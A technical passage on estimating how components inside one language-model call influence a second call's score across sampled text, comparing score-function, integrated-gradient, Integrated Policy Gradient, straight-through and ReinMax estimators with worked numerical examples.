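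Part of the input may also influence a logit too weakly to change the token. Under greedy choice, A sends *yes* because its logit of 1.95 is higher than the 0.69 for *no*. Suppose two phrases in the input contribute 0.8 and 0.7 to the logit for *yes*. Removing either one still leaves *yes* with the highest logit, so B reads the same message and returns the same score. Removing both lowers the logit for *yes* to 0.45, and A sends *no*. The attributions of 0.8 and 0.7 are correct for the logit, but neither phrase by itself made any difference to B.

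When A samples at random, a word with a small attribution can likewise have a large effect. In the run where the random number u was 0.75, A sent *no*. If the logits respond linearly to removing a word, removing *unclear* raises the probability of *yes* from 0.7 to about 0.85. The same draw then produces *yes*, and B's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, although *unclear* had an attribution of only 0.1. With a draw of 0.88, A would have sent *no* with or without the word. The log-probability of *no*, and every attribution based on it, is the same for both draws.

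In a longer message, changing one token alters the ones after it. Each row of a token-to-token table shows what influenced a word given the recorded words before it, so the row for the fifth word assumes the first four. If a different input had led A to open with *approve* instead of *reject*, the rest of the message would have been different, and the table has no rows for the words A would have written instead.

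## Can influence be averaged over all the texts a call might have sent?

The expected score is an average over too many cases to list, but a few hundred sampled runs of the chain estimate it well. Its gradient can't be sampled directly in the same way, because it adds up changes in probability, some of which are negative. The score-function estimator rewrites the gradient as an average over messages that A actually sends, which can be sampled. Ronald Williams introduced it for neural networks in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and the reinforcement learning methods that grew out of it are called policy gradients.

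### From a sum to an average

Let θ be any number inside call A that affects its probabilities, such as a logit or the activity of one component. The expected score is F = Σ_i p_i f_i. If θ has no effect on B except through the message, the scores f_i don't depend on it, so

∂F/∂θ = Σ_i f_i × ∂p_i/∂θ

The derivative of a logarithm supplies the probabilities that this sum lacks. Since ∂ log p_i/∂θ is (∂p_i/∂θ) / p_i, each change in probability equals p_i × ∂ log p_i/∂θ, and the sum becomes

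∂F/∂θ = Σ_i p_i × f_i × ∂ log p_i/∂θ = E[ f × ∂ log p/∂θ ]

where E is the average over the messages A sends. One run of the chain now gives one estimate: take the final score and multiply it by the derivative of the log-probability of the token that A sent. (Statisticians call this derivative the "score", hence the estimator's name. It has nothing to do with the final score.)

If θ is the logit for *yes* in the running example, the derivative of the log-probability is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when A sends *yes* and −0.7 when it sends either of the other tokens.

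| Token sent | Share of runs | Final score | Derivative of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *yes* | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| *no* | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.07 | 0.42 |
| *maybe* | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0.14 |

The plain estimates vary widely, and two of the three have the wrong sign. Their average over many runs is 0.7 × 0.27 − 0.2 × 0.07 − 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.14, which is the exact gradient. Their variance is 0.0447, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21, much lower than the 4.5 or so from rerunning the chain with nudged logits.

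The last column uses a *control value*, a number subtracted from the final score before the multiplication. Subtracting it does not change the average, because the derivative of the log-probability averages to Σ_i ∂p_i/∂θ, which is zero since the probabilities always add up to 1. With the expected score of 0.70 as the control value, the average is still 0.14 and the variance falls to 0.0202. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 230 runs without the control value and about 100 with it.

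Control values don't help everywhere, though. The same 0.70 has quite different effects on the three logits:

| Logit | Exact gradient | Variance, no control value | Variance, control value 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *yes* | 0.14 | 0.0447 | 0.0202 |
| *no* | −0.12 | 0.0106 | 0.0330 |
| *maybe* | −0.02 | 0.0255 | 0.0038 |

Subtracting 0.70 triples the variance for the logit of *no*. In the 70% of runs where A sends *yes*, the plain estimate is −0.18, close to the true −0.12. The subtraction moves it to −0.04, and the average stays at −0.12 only because the rarer *no* runs give −0.48. The best control value would be about 0.43 for the logit of *yes* and 0.25 for the logit of *no*. With thousands of components to attribute, using one value near the expected score is a compromise that lowers the total variance (here from 0.081 to 0.057) but makes some individual estimates worse.

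Nobody knows the expected score in advance, so in practice the control value is the average score of other runs. This value must not depend on the token sent in the run it corrects, or the influence estimate will no longer be exactly right on average.

### A second call that samples too

In a real chain A writes a message m of many tokens, and B reads it and samples an answer y. The log-probability of the whole run is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in both texts:

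log P(m, y) = Σ_i log p_A(m_i | …) + Σ_j log p_B(y_j | m, …)

Suppose h is the activity of a component that exists only in A. Given the message, B's probabilities do not depend on h, so the second sum contributes nothing to the derivative. With f the final score and b the control value,

∂F/∂h = E[ (f − b) × Σ_i ∂ log p_A(m_i | …)/∂h ]

Computing this takes one backward pass through A per run, starting from the log-probability of the message A wrote. It requires no derivative of B.

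B's own sampling adds noise. Suppose B samples "approve" or "reject", scored 1 or 0, and the average scores after A's three messages are still 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The gradient for *yes* is still 0.14, but the variance with the control value rises from 0.0202 to 0.0469. If B's probabilities are available, it's better to use the probability of "approve" as the final score than the 1 or 0 from B's sampled answer.

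If the component also acts in the second call, the second term of Schulman and colleagues' theorem returns. This is common, because many chains run the same model twice with different prompts, so the same neuron is active in both. The gradient is then

∂F/∂h = E[ f × ∂ log p_A(m)/∂h ] + E[ ∂f/∂h ]

Suppose one unit of a neuron's activity raises A's logit for *yes* by 1. In B, it lowers the score after *yes* by 0.2 and raises the score after *no* by 0.1. The route through the message contributes 0.14, and the direct route contributes 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.12. The neuron's total effect on the expected score is only 0.02, although either route alone would make the neuron look important. If the score depends only on an answer that B samples, the estimate is instead the score multiplied by ∂ log p_A(m)/∂h + ∂ log p_B(y | m)/∂h.

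### Why long messages are expensive

Every token A writes adds a term to the sum over tokens. The final score multiplies every term, even those for tokens that had no effect on B.

Suppose a message has 100 tokens and B responds only to the first. The other 99 are independent draws with the same three probabilities, and the component raises the logit for *yes* at every position. The true gradient is still 0.14. Each irrelevant token adds a term to the estimate that averages zero but has a variance of about 0.125 without a control value and 0.022 with one.

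| Message | Variance with control value 0.70 | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.020 | about 100 |
| 100 tokens | 2.2 | about 11,000 |
| 10 messages of 100 tokens, component active in all | 22 | about 110,000 |

The variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens at which the component acts. Adding calls has the same effect as adding tokens if the component acts in every call. If it acts only in the first call, the later calls add a different kind of noise by making the final score vary between runs with the same first message.

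A better control value can remove most of this added variance. A token's control value may depend on everything written before that token, so the ideal choice is the expected score just before A wrote it. In the example, the first token settles the final score, so from the second token on, the expected score equals the final one and every term gets a weight of zero. The variance then returns to 0.020. But the expected score at each point in a message is unknown, and estimating it requires either restarting the chain many times from that point or training a separate model to predict it. Other low-variance methods instead keep real tokens and compare closely matched runs.

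### Activations instead of weights

Reinforcement learning uses this estimator to train models, with the model's weights in place of θ. A run that scores above the control value shifts the weights to make its text more probable. The same arithmetic applies to systems of several calls, and Lu and colleagues train the layered calls of *NeuroMAS* this way.

For attribution, the weights do not change, and θ is an activation, a number that the model computes while reading a particular text. Once a text is fixed, its log-probability is a differentiable function of the activations at every layer, so the software that computes gradients for training can also compute gradients with respect to activations. The result is one number per component, measuring how much the expected score would change with a small change in that component's activity.

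Attribution with the text held fixed uses the gradient of the log-probability of the one message A sent. The score-function estimator computes the same kind of gradient for many sampled messages and weights each by how well that message turned out. In the expense claim example, the derivatives of the log-probabilities of *yes*, *no* and *maybe* with respect to the word *unclear* are −0.4, 0.1 and 2.6. A method that uses only the run that sent *no* gives 0.1. Multiplying each derivative by its message's final score minus 0.70 gives −0.08, −0.06 and −0.52, and the average over runs is −0.12, the exact value. The *maybe* runs contribute more than 40% of that average, although they are only a tenth of all runs.

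### Averaging along a path as well

A gradient describes small changes, while most questions about components concern large ones, such as what would happen without this neuron. *Integrated gradients* is a standard way to get from small changes to a large one. It picks a *reference point* h′, often zero, moves the activation in steps from h′ to its actual value h, computes the gradient at each step and averages:

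attribution = (h − h′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h at h′ + α(h − h′) dα

If several components move together, their attributions add up to F(h) − F(h′), the difference between the real network and the network at the reference point.

In a simple example, A has a component whose activity is 1 and which adds 1.95 to the logit for *yes*. Without it, *yes* is only as likely as *maybe*, the probabilities become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the expected score is 0.40. The component therefore raises the expected score by 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The gradient at its actual activity is only 0.27. As the activity increases from 0 to 1, the gradient rises from 0.24 to 0.32 and then falls to 0.27, with an average of 0.30.

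The idea of combining such a path with the score-function estimator comes from work on *circuits*, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. They chose a dataset and a metric that bring out the behaviour, then used activation patching, which swaps activations between runs on different inputs, to see which units matter. The paper automates part of this process. Faster versions replace the many swaps with gradients, so they have stayed within a single pass through the network, where no sampling step blocks the gradient.

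Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of that paper's authors and formerly a scientist at the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, to carry the method across sampled text. The proposal concerns a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", but the mathematics is the same for a message between two calls. Each connection j in the network gets a switch z_j between 0 and 1, and the value it carries is

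v_j = z_j × v_j(x) + (1 − z_j) × v_j(x′)

Here x is the real input and x′ is a corrupted version of it. At z_j = 1 the connection carries its normal value, and at 0 it carries what it would have carried on the corrupted input. The method then has four steps:

1. Set all the switches to the same value, starting at 0.
2. Let the altered network write a number of texts, one token at a time, corrupting each new token as well so that v_j(x′) stays defined.
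3. Measure how far the behaviour departs from that of the original network, multiply by the gradient of the log-probability of the text with respect to every z_j, and average over the texts.
4. Repeat with the switches at higher values up to 1, and add up the results for each connection.

A connection's total estimates its influence on the behaviour through all the texts the network might have written. The switches can also apply to neurons or attention heads, or to one component at a single point in the text.

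The proposal did not include an implementation. One stated reason is that fast text-generation software cannot blend normal and corrupted activations while it writes. The proposal also does not specify how to corrupt a token that the network has just sampled. In single-pass work, researchers prepare each corrupted input by hand, for example by exchanging two names in a sentence. The stated gradient formula also omits a term. The proposal's measure of departure depends on the altered network's own outputs, and so on the switches, which means the gradient should include the direct term E[∂f/∂h] as well as the score-function term. The formula is complete if the measure depends only on the text, for example if it measures whether the final answer is correct.

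### Integrated Policy Gradient

A method with the same two ingredients has since been tried on language models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, call it Integrated Policy Gradient, or IPG, and use it to find the components behind a model's ability to solve mathematics problems. For component i, with activity h_{t,i} at step t of a text τ, the attribution is

IPG_i = Σ_t (h_{t,i} − h′_{t,i}) ∫₀¹ E_τ[ ∂ log π(a_t | s_t; h′_t + α(h_t − h′_t)) / ∂h_{t,i} × A(s_t, a_t) ] dα

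Here π is the model's probability for the next token, a_t is the token it wrote, and s_t is everything before that token. The weight A, called the *advantage*, corresponds to f − b. The final score can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the output of a separate model that rates answers. As written, the formula pairs each activation only with the token produced at the same step, so it omits the activation's influence on later tokens through attention.

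To compute the advantage, Li and colleagues sample three or five answers to a question, subtract the group's average score from each answer's score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. This scheme, GRPO, is common in training, but for attribution the division is a problem because the results no longer measure influence in units of the final score. For example, scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 give the same weights as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If answers can score only 0 or 1, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes nothing. For a question that the model answers correctly nine times in ten, this happens in 73% of groups of three.

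#### Which texts the average covers

The proposal samples new texts from the altered network at every step of the path. IPG's main formula instead averages over texts from the original model and uses the altered model only to compute how probable those texts are. The formulas used in the actual computation, including the one with GRPO, do the same. Li and colleagues present not needing new texts from an altered model as an advantage of IPG. Generating text is slow, and they use ten steps along each path.

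In the appendix, however, they derive the property that makes integrated gradients attractive, which is that the attributions add up to the difference between the original expected score and the expected score at the reference point. The derivation defines the expected score at each step as an average over texts from the altered model, so the property holds for the appendix's version of the method but not for the main formula.

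The example shows the size of the gap. With texts from the altered call at every step, the component that adds 1.95 to the logit for *yes* gets its correct value of 0.30. With texts from the original call and a control value of 0.70, every step of the path gives 0.27, the ordinary gradient at the actual activity, so in this simple case the path contributes nothing. (In a deep network the logits do not change in a straight line with the activation, and the steps would differ.) What the main formula adds up to in general is

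E_original[ A × (log p_original(τ) − log p_reference(τ)) ]

This quantity has no upper limit. Suppose removing the component lowered the probability of *yes* to 0.001. The expected score would fall from 0.70 to 0.23, so the component contributes 0.47. The main formula gives 1.09, which is more than the highest score the chain can produce.

Weighting each original text by the ratio of its probability under the altered model to its probability under the original would correct the mismatch. Each weight is a product of per-token ratios, so for texts of several hundred tokens, a few samples would have nearly all the weight. Without the correction, IPG is a way of ranking components. Its first step back from the actual activation accurately reflects the running system, but each later step combines the original system's texts with the altered system's gradients, so the average over steps describes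 neither system.

#### The evidence from mathematics problems

IPG ranks components well in the experiments. In the clearest test, Li and colleagues switched off parts of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Setting the features with the highest IPG scores to zero cut accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 63.0% to 28.8%, while zeroing random features cut it only to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the score fell from 12.1 to 10.8 with the IPG features zeroed and to 9.8 with random ones zeroed, so the damage was specific to mathematics.

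A second test compares IPG's ranking with a more direct measurement. Li and colleagues switched off random groups of neurons while the model generated answers, then counted how many answers were still correct. They used the neurons from the most damaging groups, about 5% of the layer, as a reference set.

| Method | Overlap with the reference set, Qwen | Overlap, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
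| IPG | 0.305 | 0.246 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation) | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| Random | 0.064 | 0.064 |

On the DeepSeek model, whose answers to these problems run to about 4,000 tokens, the methods without sampling do no better than chance, and IPG still does about four times as well. An overlap of 0.305 means that IPG's list misses about 70% of the reference neurons. Some of those neurons must be unimportant ones that are in the reference set only because they share a group with an important one, so it's hard to know what overlap a perfect method would reach.

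The remaining tests amplify the selected neurons instead of removing them, to see whether the model improves. The differences are much smaller here. These are the results for Qwen on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, a harder set of 30 problems:

| Neurons chosen by | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 63.0 | 10.0 |
| Random choice | 63.2 | 16.7 |
| Integrated gradients, text held fixed | 64.4 | 13.3 |
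| Policy gradient without a path | 64.6 | 16.7 |
| IPG | 65.8 | 20.0 |

On AIME, the rise from 10.0% to 20.0% means three more problems solved, and random neurons give a gain of two. Using the path instead of the plain policy gradient adds only one problem on AIME and six on MATH-500, which is consistent with the doubt about what the path measures. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IPG neurons raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 23.2% to 27.3%, but random neurons raised it to 27.8%.

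The integrated gradients row comes close to a direct comparison with fixed-text attribution. For integrated gradients, Li and colleagues sampled a text, held its tokens fixed and attributed the log-probability of the answer. IPG did better on all four benchmarks they tried. But IPG also had a different target, the quality of the outcome, as they acknowledge. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage comes from averaging over texts and how much from rewarding good answers.

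IPG's attributions come from texts sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.8, but most of the evaluation uses greedy decoding, so the expected score that IPG attributes belongs to a different setting of the system from the one tested. A smaller test with sampled answers also showed improvements, from 76.4% to 77.8% on MATH-500, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. Every experiment has one model writing one text. The estimator would apply unchanged to two calls, with B's result as the final score and the gradients taken in A, but Li and colleagues did not test this. B would then add its own noise to the score, and samples of three or five texts are already very small.

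### Is long text too chaotic?

The discussion under the Alignment Forum proposal raised a more general objection. Long generated texts have butterfly effects, where one different word near the beginning can change everything after it. If the final score depends this erratically on the activations, a gradient may reveal little about what a component does.

A reply in the same discussion distinguishes chaos in a neuron's effect from chaos in the estimate of that effect. If tiny changes can shift the expected score wildly, no method will estimate the effect well. But single runs can be erratic while their average changes smoothly, and then the amount of noise depends on the choice of estimator. The reply cites earlier findings that chaos affects policy gradients less than methods that differentiate through every step of a process.

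Those findings come from systems with continuous states. In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) found that in simulated control tasks, gradients computed by differentiating through a long simulation could become enormous and point in practically random directions, while score-function estimates stayed usable. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) traced the same failure in physics simulations, recurrent networks and learned training algorithms to the repeated multiplication of derivatives. If each step enlarges a disturbance by 10%, a hundred steps enlarge it to almost 14,000 times its original size. The score-function estimator adds one term per token instead of multiplying derivatives, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of the length.

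For text, this answers only part of the objection. The step-by-step derivative that chaos ruins doesn't exist for sampled tokens, so improving on it proves little. Growth with the square root also still matters, as the 11,000 runs for a 100-token message showed. And even a perfectly estimated gradient is reliable over a smaller range of changes when texts are longer. In the example, raising the logit for *yes* by 0.1 at a single token changes the distribution of messages by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001. Doing so at each of 1,000 tokens changes it by about 1. The call is then writing noticeably different texts, for which the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide. Integrating along a path can deal with that if the texts come from the altered model at every step.

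The reply also suggests a plainer alternative: run the chain many times with a component and many times without it, and compare the average scores. For the component worth 0.30, a hundred runs of each kind give a standard error of about 0.05. This error does not grow with the length of the message, because scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. But each component needs its own set of runs, whereas one set of runs gives score-function estimates for every component in A. A hundred runs for each of 100,000 components would be ten million runs. It makes sense to use the gradients to pick a short list of components and use reruns to check it, much as Li and colleagues did when they switched off the features that IPG had ranked highest.

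## What does the straight-through estimator differentiate?

The score-function estimator needs many runs because it uses only one number from call B, the final score. When B's weights are available, a backward pass through B also gives the derivative of the score with respect to every number in B's input embeddings. The *straight-through estimator* uses those derivatives to carry a gradient back across the sampling step and into A. It needs only one run and one backward pass. Its estimates often vary much less than the score-function estimator's, but their average can be wrong, sometimes in sign.

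### A real token forwards, a softmax derivative backwards

We can write A's message as a list of weights, x = (x_yes, x_no, x_maybe), with one weight per token. The token *no* is then (0, 1, 0). B reads the sum of the token embeddings, each multiplied by its weight. The same calculation would work for a blend such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), called a *soft token*, but with this estimator B only reads real, or *hard*, tokens.

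On the backward pass, the software treats x as if it had been the list of probabilities p, which does have a derivative. Three lines of code are enough:

```
p = softmax(z)
D = one_hot(sample(p))
x = p - stop_gradient(p) + D
```

The function `stop_gradient` returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward pass, the two copies of p cancel, so x equals the sampled token D. In the backward pass, only the first p contributes to the gradient. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the procedure in this form.

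Let s_i be the slope of B's score with respect to x_i, measured at the token A sent. The estimate for logit z_k is

Σ_i s_i × ∂p_i/∂z_k = p_k × (s_k − Σ_i p_i s_i)

This has the same form as the exact gradient, p_k × (f_k − F), but uses B's slopes instead of B's scores. Computing those slopes requires access to B's internals, so the method doesn't work with a model behind a commercial API. The method also needs A's tokens to match B's one for one, because B must have an embedding for every entry in A's list.

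Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. For artificial neurons that output either 0 or 1, they passed the gradient back as if the output equalled the input. They also tried multiplying by the derivative of the sigmoid, the two-option counterpart of softmax, but training went better without it. The version for tokens keeps the softmax derivative. Bengio and colleagues called the method "clearly a biased estimator" and claimed that the gradient estimate has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not that this is guaranteed for deeper networks.

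### Estimating the scores of tokens that A did not send

The estimator has a justification that its origin as a programming trick doesn't suggest. Suppose A sent token j. Because the changes in probability add up to zero, the exact gradient stays the same if we subtract f_j from every score:

∂F/∂z_k = Σ_i (f_i − f_j) × ∂p_i/∂z_k

The run reveals f_j, but none of the scores B would have returned for other tokens. B's slopes at token j give an estimate of them. A first-order Taylor expansion assumes that the score keeps changing at the rate it has at j, all the way to token i:

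f_i − f_j ≈ s_i − s_j

When we put this into the formula, s_j drops out for the same reason f_j did, leaving the straight-through estimate. The estimator therefore uses the exact formula for the gradient but replaces the unknown scores with straight-line extrapolations from the token A sent. Liu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the estimator's average with any number of tokens, and *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) gives a similar derivation.

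If B's score is linear in x, the extrapolation is exact. The simplest function that gives the right scores for the three tokens is

f(x) = 0.9 x_yes + 0.1 x_no + 0.5 x_maybe

Its slopes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 everywhere, so the estimate for the logit of *yes* is 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.70) = 0.14 regardless of which token A sends. A single run gives the exact answer, while the score-function estimator needed about 100 runs to come within a tenth of it.

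This exactness requires the backward softmax to match the one the system samples from. Many implementations use a separate temperature for the backward pass. Liu and colleagues found that training went best with this temperature at 1 or above, and explain that a higher temperature reduces the variance of the estimates but not their bias. With a backward temperature of 2 and ordinary sampling, the estimate for *yes* would be 0.08 instead of 0.14, even though B is linear.

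*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) puts the condition for low bias another way: the average score over real choices should be close to the score of the average choice. It studies simulations of large populations, and the approximation is reasonable there because individual randomness often averages out, but a single message passed between two calls has no population to average over.

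### A curve between the tokens can reverse the sign

Suppose we now add the term 2 x_yes (1 − x_yes) to B's score. The term is zero when x_yes is 0 or 1, as it is for every real token, so B still returns the same three scores and no experiment with real messages could detect the change. The exact gradient for the logit of *yes* is therefore still 0.14.

The new term does change the slopes. Its derivative with respect to x_yes is 2 − 4 x_yes, which is −2 at *yes* and +2 at the other two tokens. In the 70% of runs where A sends *yes*, the slope for *yes* falls from 0.9 to −1.1. Extrapolating from there predicts that B would return 2.1 after *no* and 2.5 after *maybe*, when the real scores are 0.1 and 0.5. *Yes* now looks like the worst message A could send, and the estimate for its logit is −0.28. In the other 30% of runs the estimate is 0.56. The average is

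0.7 × (−0.28) + 0.3 × 0.56 = −0.028

The sign is wrong, and more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The estimates for *no* and *maybe* average −0.008 and 0.036, but the true values are −0.12 and −0.02, so *maybe* appears to be the most influential of the three logits when it is the least.

The value −0.028 describes a different system, in which B reads the soft token (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) instead of a sampled word. B's score would then be 0.70 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.12, and the derivative of that score with respect to the logit of *yes* is exactly −0.028. The match holds for any score that is quadratic in x, because the slopes change linearly, so the average slope over real tokens equals the slope at the average token.

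If the score is a probability, it cannot be 1.12, but a smaller added term avoids this problem. The term x_yes (1 − x_yes)(2 x_yes − 1) is also zero at every real token and never exceeds 0.1 in size, and with it B's score stays between 0 and 1 for every possible blend. Its slope is −1 at all three real tokens, so the straight-through estimate for *yes* is 0.14 − 0.21 = −0.07 in every run, with no scatter to suggest a problem. This estimate matches neither the true gradient of the running system, which is still 0.14, nor the gradient for a B that reads the soft token, which would be 0.19.

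*A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) explains that, in general, the exact gradient depends on the discrete derivative, meaning the difference between the scores for real choices. The straight-through estimator instead uses the neural network's ordinary derivative, which can differ between two networks that give every real choice the same score.

With greedy choice, the straight-through estimates may not be the gradient of any reasonable smoothed system. *AAC* (2026), a paper on shortest-path search, gives a small counterexample. A system chooses between two options with values 2 and −1 and is scored on the absolute value of its choice, so the options score 2 and 1. A blend with weight p on the first option scores |3p − 1|, which has slope +3 at p = 0.4. At that p, the greedy system picks the second option, whose value is negative, so the straight-through estimate is −3. The estimate is −3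 for every p below 0.5 and +3 for every p above it, so it integrates to zero from p = 0 to p = 1. But any continuous function that matches the real scores at both ends must rise by 1 over that range, so these estimates cannot be its derivative.

The curves in these examples are invented, so they don't show that the estimator fails on any particular language model. A real B may be close enough to linear between the relevant tokens for the estimate to be good. But ordinary training gives B only real tokens as input, so it directly trains B's outputs after *yes* and after *no* and shapes the slopes between those tokens only indirectly. The accuracy of the estimate therefore has to be measured for each model, and to some extent for each pair of tokens.

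### ReinMax: using the slope at both ends

Liu and colleagues' derivation also suggests an improvement. When estimating the difference between two scores, one can average the slopes at both tokens instead of relying on the slope at one:

f_i − f_j ≈ ½ × [(s_i − s_j) measured at token j + (s_i − s_j) measured at token i]

This is Heun's method, a standard technique for solving differential equations, and it is exact for quadratic functions. With the first curve, the slopes of −2 at *yes* and +2 at *no* cancel, leaving the correct difference between the two scores.

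A single run supplies slopes only at the token A sent. Liu and colleagues solve this with an estimator called ReinMax, which weights each run's slopes so that the average over runs matches the two-ended formula. Let q be the midpoint between the probabilities and the sampled token, for example (0.85, 0.1, 0.05) when A sends *yes*. The estimate for logit k is then

2 × q_k × (s_k − Σ_i q_i s_i) − ½ × p_k × (s_k − Σ_i p_i s_i)

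It costs almost nothing extra to compute and needs no second derivatives. In the running example, the estimates for the logit of *yes* are:

| Token sent | Share of runs | Linear B, straight-through | Linear B, ReinMax | First curve, straight-through | First curve, ReinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *yes* | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| *no* | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| *maybe* | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
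| Average | | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.028 | 0.14 |
| Variance | | 0 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

ReinMax corrects the sign on average, but most single runs still give the wrong sign, and the variance is higher than before. The score-function estimator with a control value has a variance of 0.02 here and is exact for every possible B. It is the better choice for a message this short.

ReinMax also fails on the second curve. The slope is −1 at both ends, so averaging the two ends changes nothing, and ReinMax also gives −0.07. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) describes straight-through as unbiased for linear functions and ReinMax as unbiased for polynomials up to degree two. He and Wu build estimators that are exact up to any chosen degree and bound the remaining bias by the size of the lowest-order derivative not covered. They also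 prove that for common discrete variables, no weighting of the downstream derivatives can be exact for every differentiable function. Raising the degree can also increase variance a lot. They expect small biases to be common for sufficiently smooth neural networks, which is plausible, but we can't use their bound to determine whether a particular language model is smooth enough over the distance between two words.

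### Bias, variance and the size of the tests

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on accuracy. They trained variational autoencoders to compress images of handwritten digits into a few discrete choices and then reconstruct the images from them. With four choices of eight options each, there are only 4,096 possible codes, so they could compute the exact gradient and compare its direction with that of each estimate. ReinMax was closer to the exact direction than the other methods throughout training.

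ReinMax also did better than straight-through as a training method. On ListOps, where a network must learn to parse nested arithmetic-like expressions, test accuracy was 68.1% with ReinMax and 66.3% with straight-through, although the spread between runs was about one point. In a simpler optimisation problem with 128 binary choices, straight-through did badly whether the objective used a power of 1.5, 2 or 3, while ReinMax came close to the best possible result. Methods based on the score function did better than ReinMax on easier problems with larger batches, and worse on harder ones.

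Wang and Bui (2026) found in *Beyond ReinMax* that ReinMax's lower bias comes with higher variance. With a fixed set of images and 1,024 samples of the discrete choices, the standard deviation was 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for straight-through. They attribute most of the noise to q, which depends on the sampled token. Using the most probable token in q instead of the sampled one cut the standard deviation to 2.87, but it raised the bias so much that the method no longer worked in practice.

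Their two new estimators reduce the noise less drastically. *ReinMax-Rao* uses the Gumbel version of straight-through to replace the noisy part with an average over the random numbers that could have produced the same token. *ReinMax-CV* keeps the original formula and subtracts a correlated estimate, much as a control variate does. In the 4,096-code setting, bias increased and variance decreased from ReinMax to ReinMax-CV to ReinMax-Rao. All three were closer to the exact direction than the older methods.

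The differences in training are small. These are Wang and Bui's losses on test images, where lower is better:

| Estimator | 4 choices of 8 options | 8 choices of 64 options | 30 choices of 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.01 | 115.45 | 136.45 |
| ReinMax | 127.27 | 103.35 | 100.80 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.60 | 102.76 | 101.01 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.63 | 102.96 | 100.49 |

The straight-through figure in the last column needs some caution because Wang and Bui report a loss of 136.73 on the training images for the same setting, where Liu and colleagues had reported 112.63. The two papers nearly agree on ReinMax. With either straight-through figure, moving to ReinMax makes a far larger difference than anything added since. A later estimator by Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026) has lower variance than ReinMax in theory, but He and Wu report that it isn't consistently better in experiments.

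Wang and Bui also explain why this approach is hard to improve. Averaging the slopes at two ends amounts to using the trapezium rule to estimate the area under a curve. A more accurate rule would need either the slope halfway between two tokens, which means running B on a blend of them, or second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

No language model read another's text in these experiments. The largest choice in either paper had 64 options, whereas a language model chooses among about 100,000, and the network after the sampling step was a small image decoder or parser. Wang and Bui suggest that low variance matters more than low bias as the number of options grows. Their finding concerns which estimator trains best, and it does not establish that an individual attribution has the correct sign.

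### Why good training doesn't establish good attribution

People usually defend the straight-through estimator by pointing to its results. In Bengio and colleagues' own experiment, 2,000 on-off switches controlled parts of a network that classified handwritten digits. The version trained with straight-through misclassified 1.39% of test images, the lowest rate of the seven versions compared. An unbiased estimator gave 1.89%. *MuProp* (2015) also states that the method works well in practice, but reports that its own unbiased estimator did significantly better on some tasks.

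Training can succeed with inaccurate gradients, however. A small step improves the expected score if it points even roughly in the direction of the exact gradient. Suppose an estimator returned 0.20 for *yes*, 0.05 for *no* and −0.25 for *maybe* in the running example. A small step in that direction would still raise the expected score, because its dot product with the exact gradient is positive: 0.14 × 0.20 − 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.027. As an attribution, the estimate would be badly misleading, because it has the wrong sign for *no* and ranks *maybe* as the most influential logit. The comparisons of direction by Liu and colleagues and by Wang and Bui can hide such errors, because they summarise agreement over all components at once.

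Training also corrects itself, because the system runs again with real samples after every step and a poor step shows up in the next scores. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) points out that once a network reaches 100% accuracy on its training data, the bias of the estimator used to train it no longer matters. Attribution has no point at which the bias stops mattering, because the estimate is itself the result.

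Another difference is that the layers after the sampling step usually learn at the same time as the layers before it. The later layers may develop informative slopes at real choices, since a network without them would train badly under this estimator. In a chain of two already trained language models, neither model's training favored such slopes.

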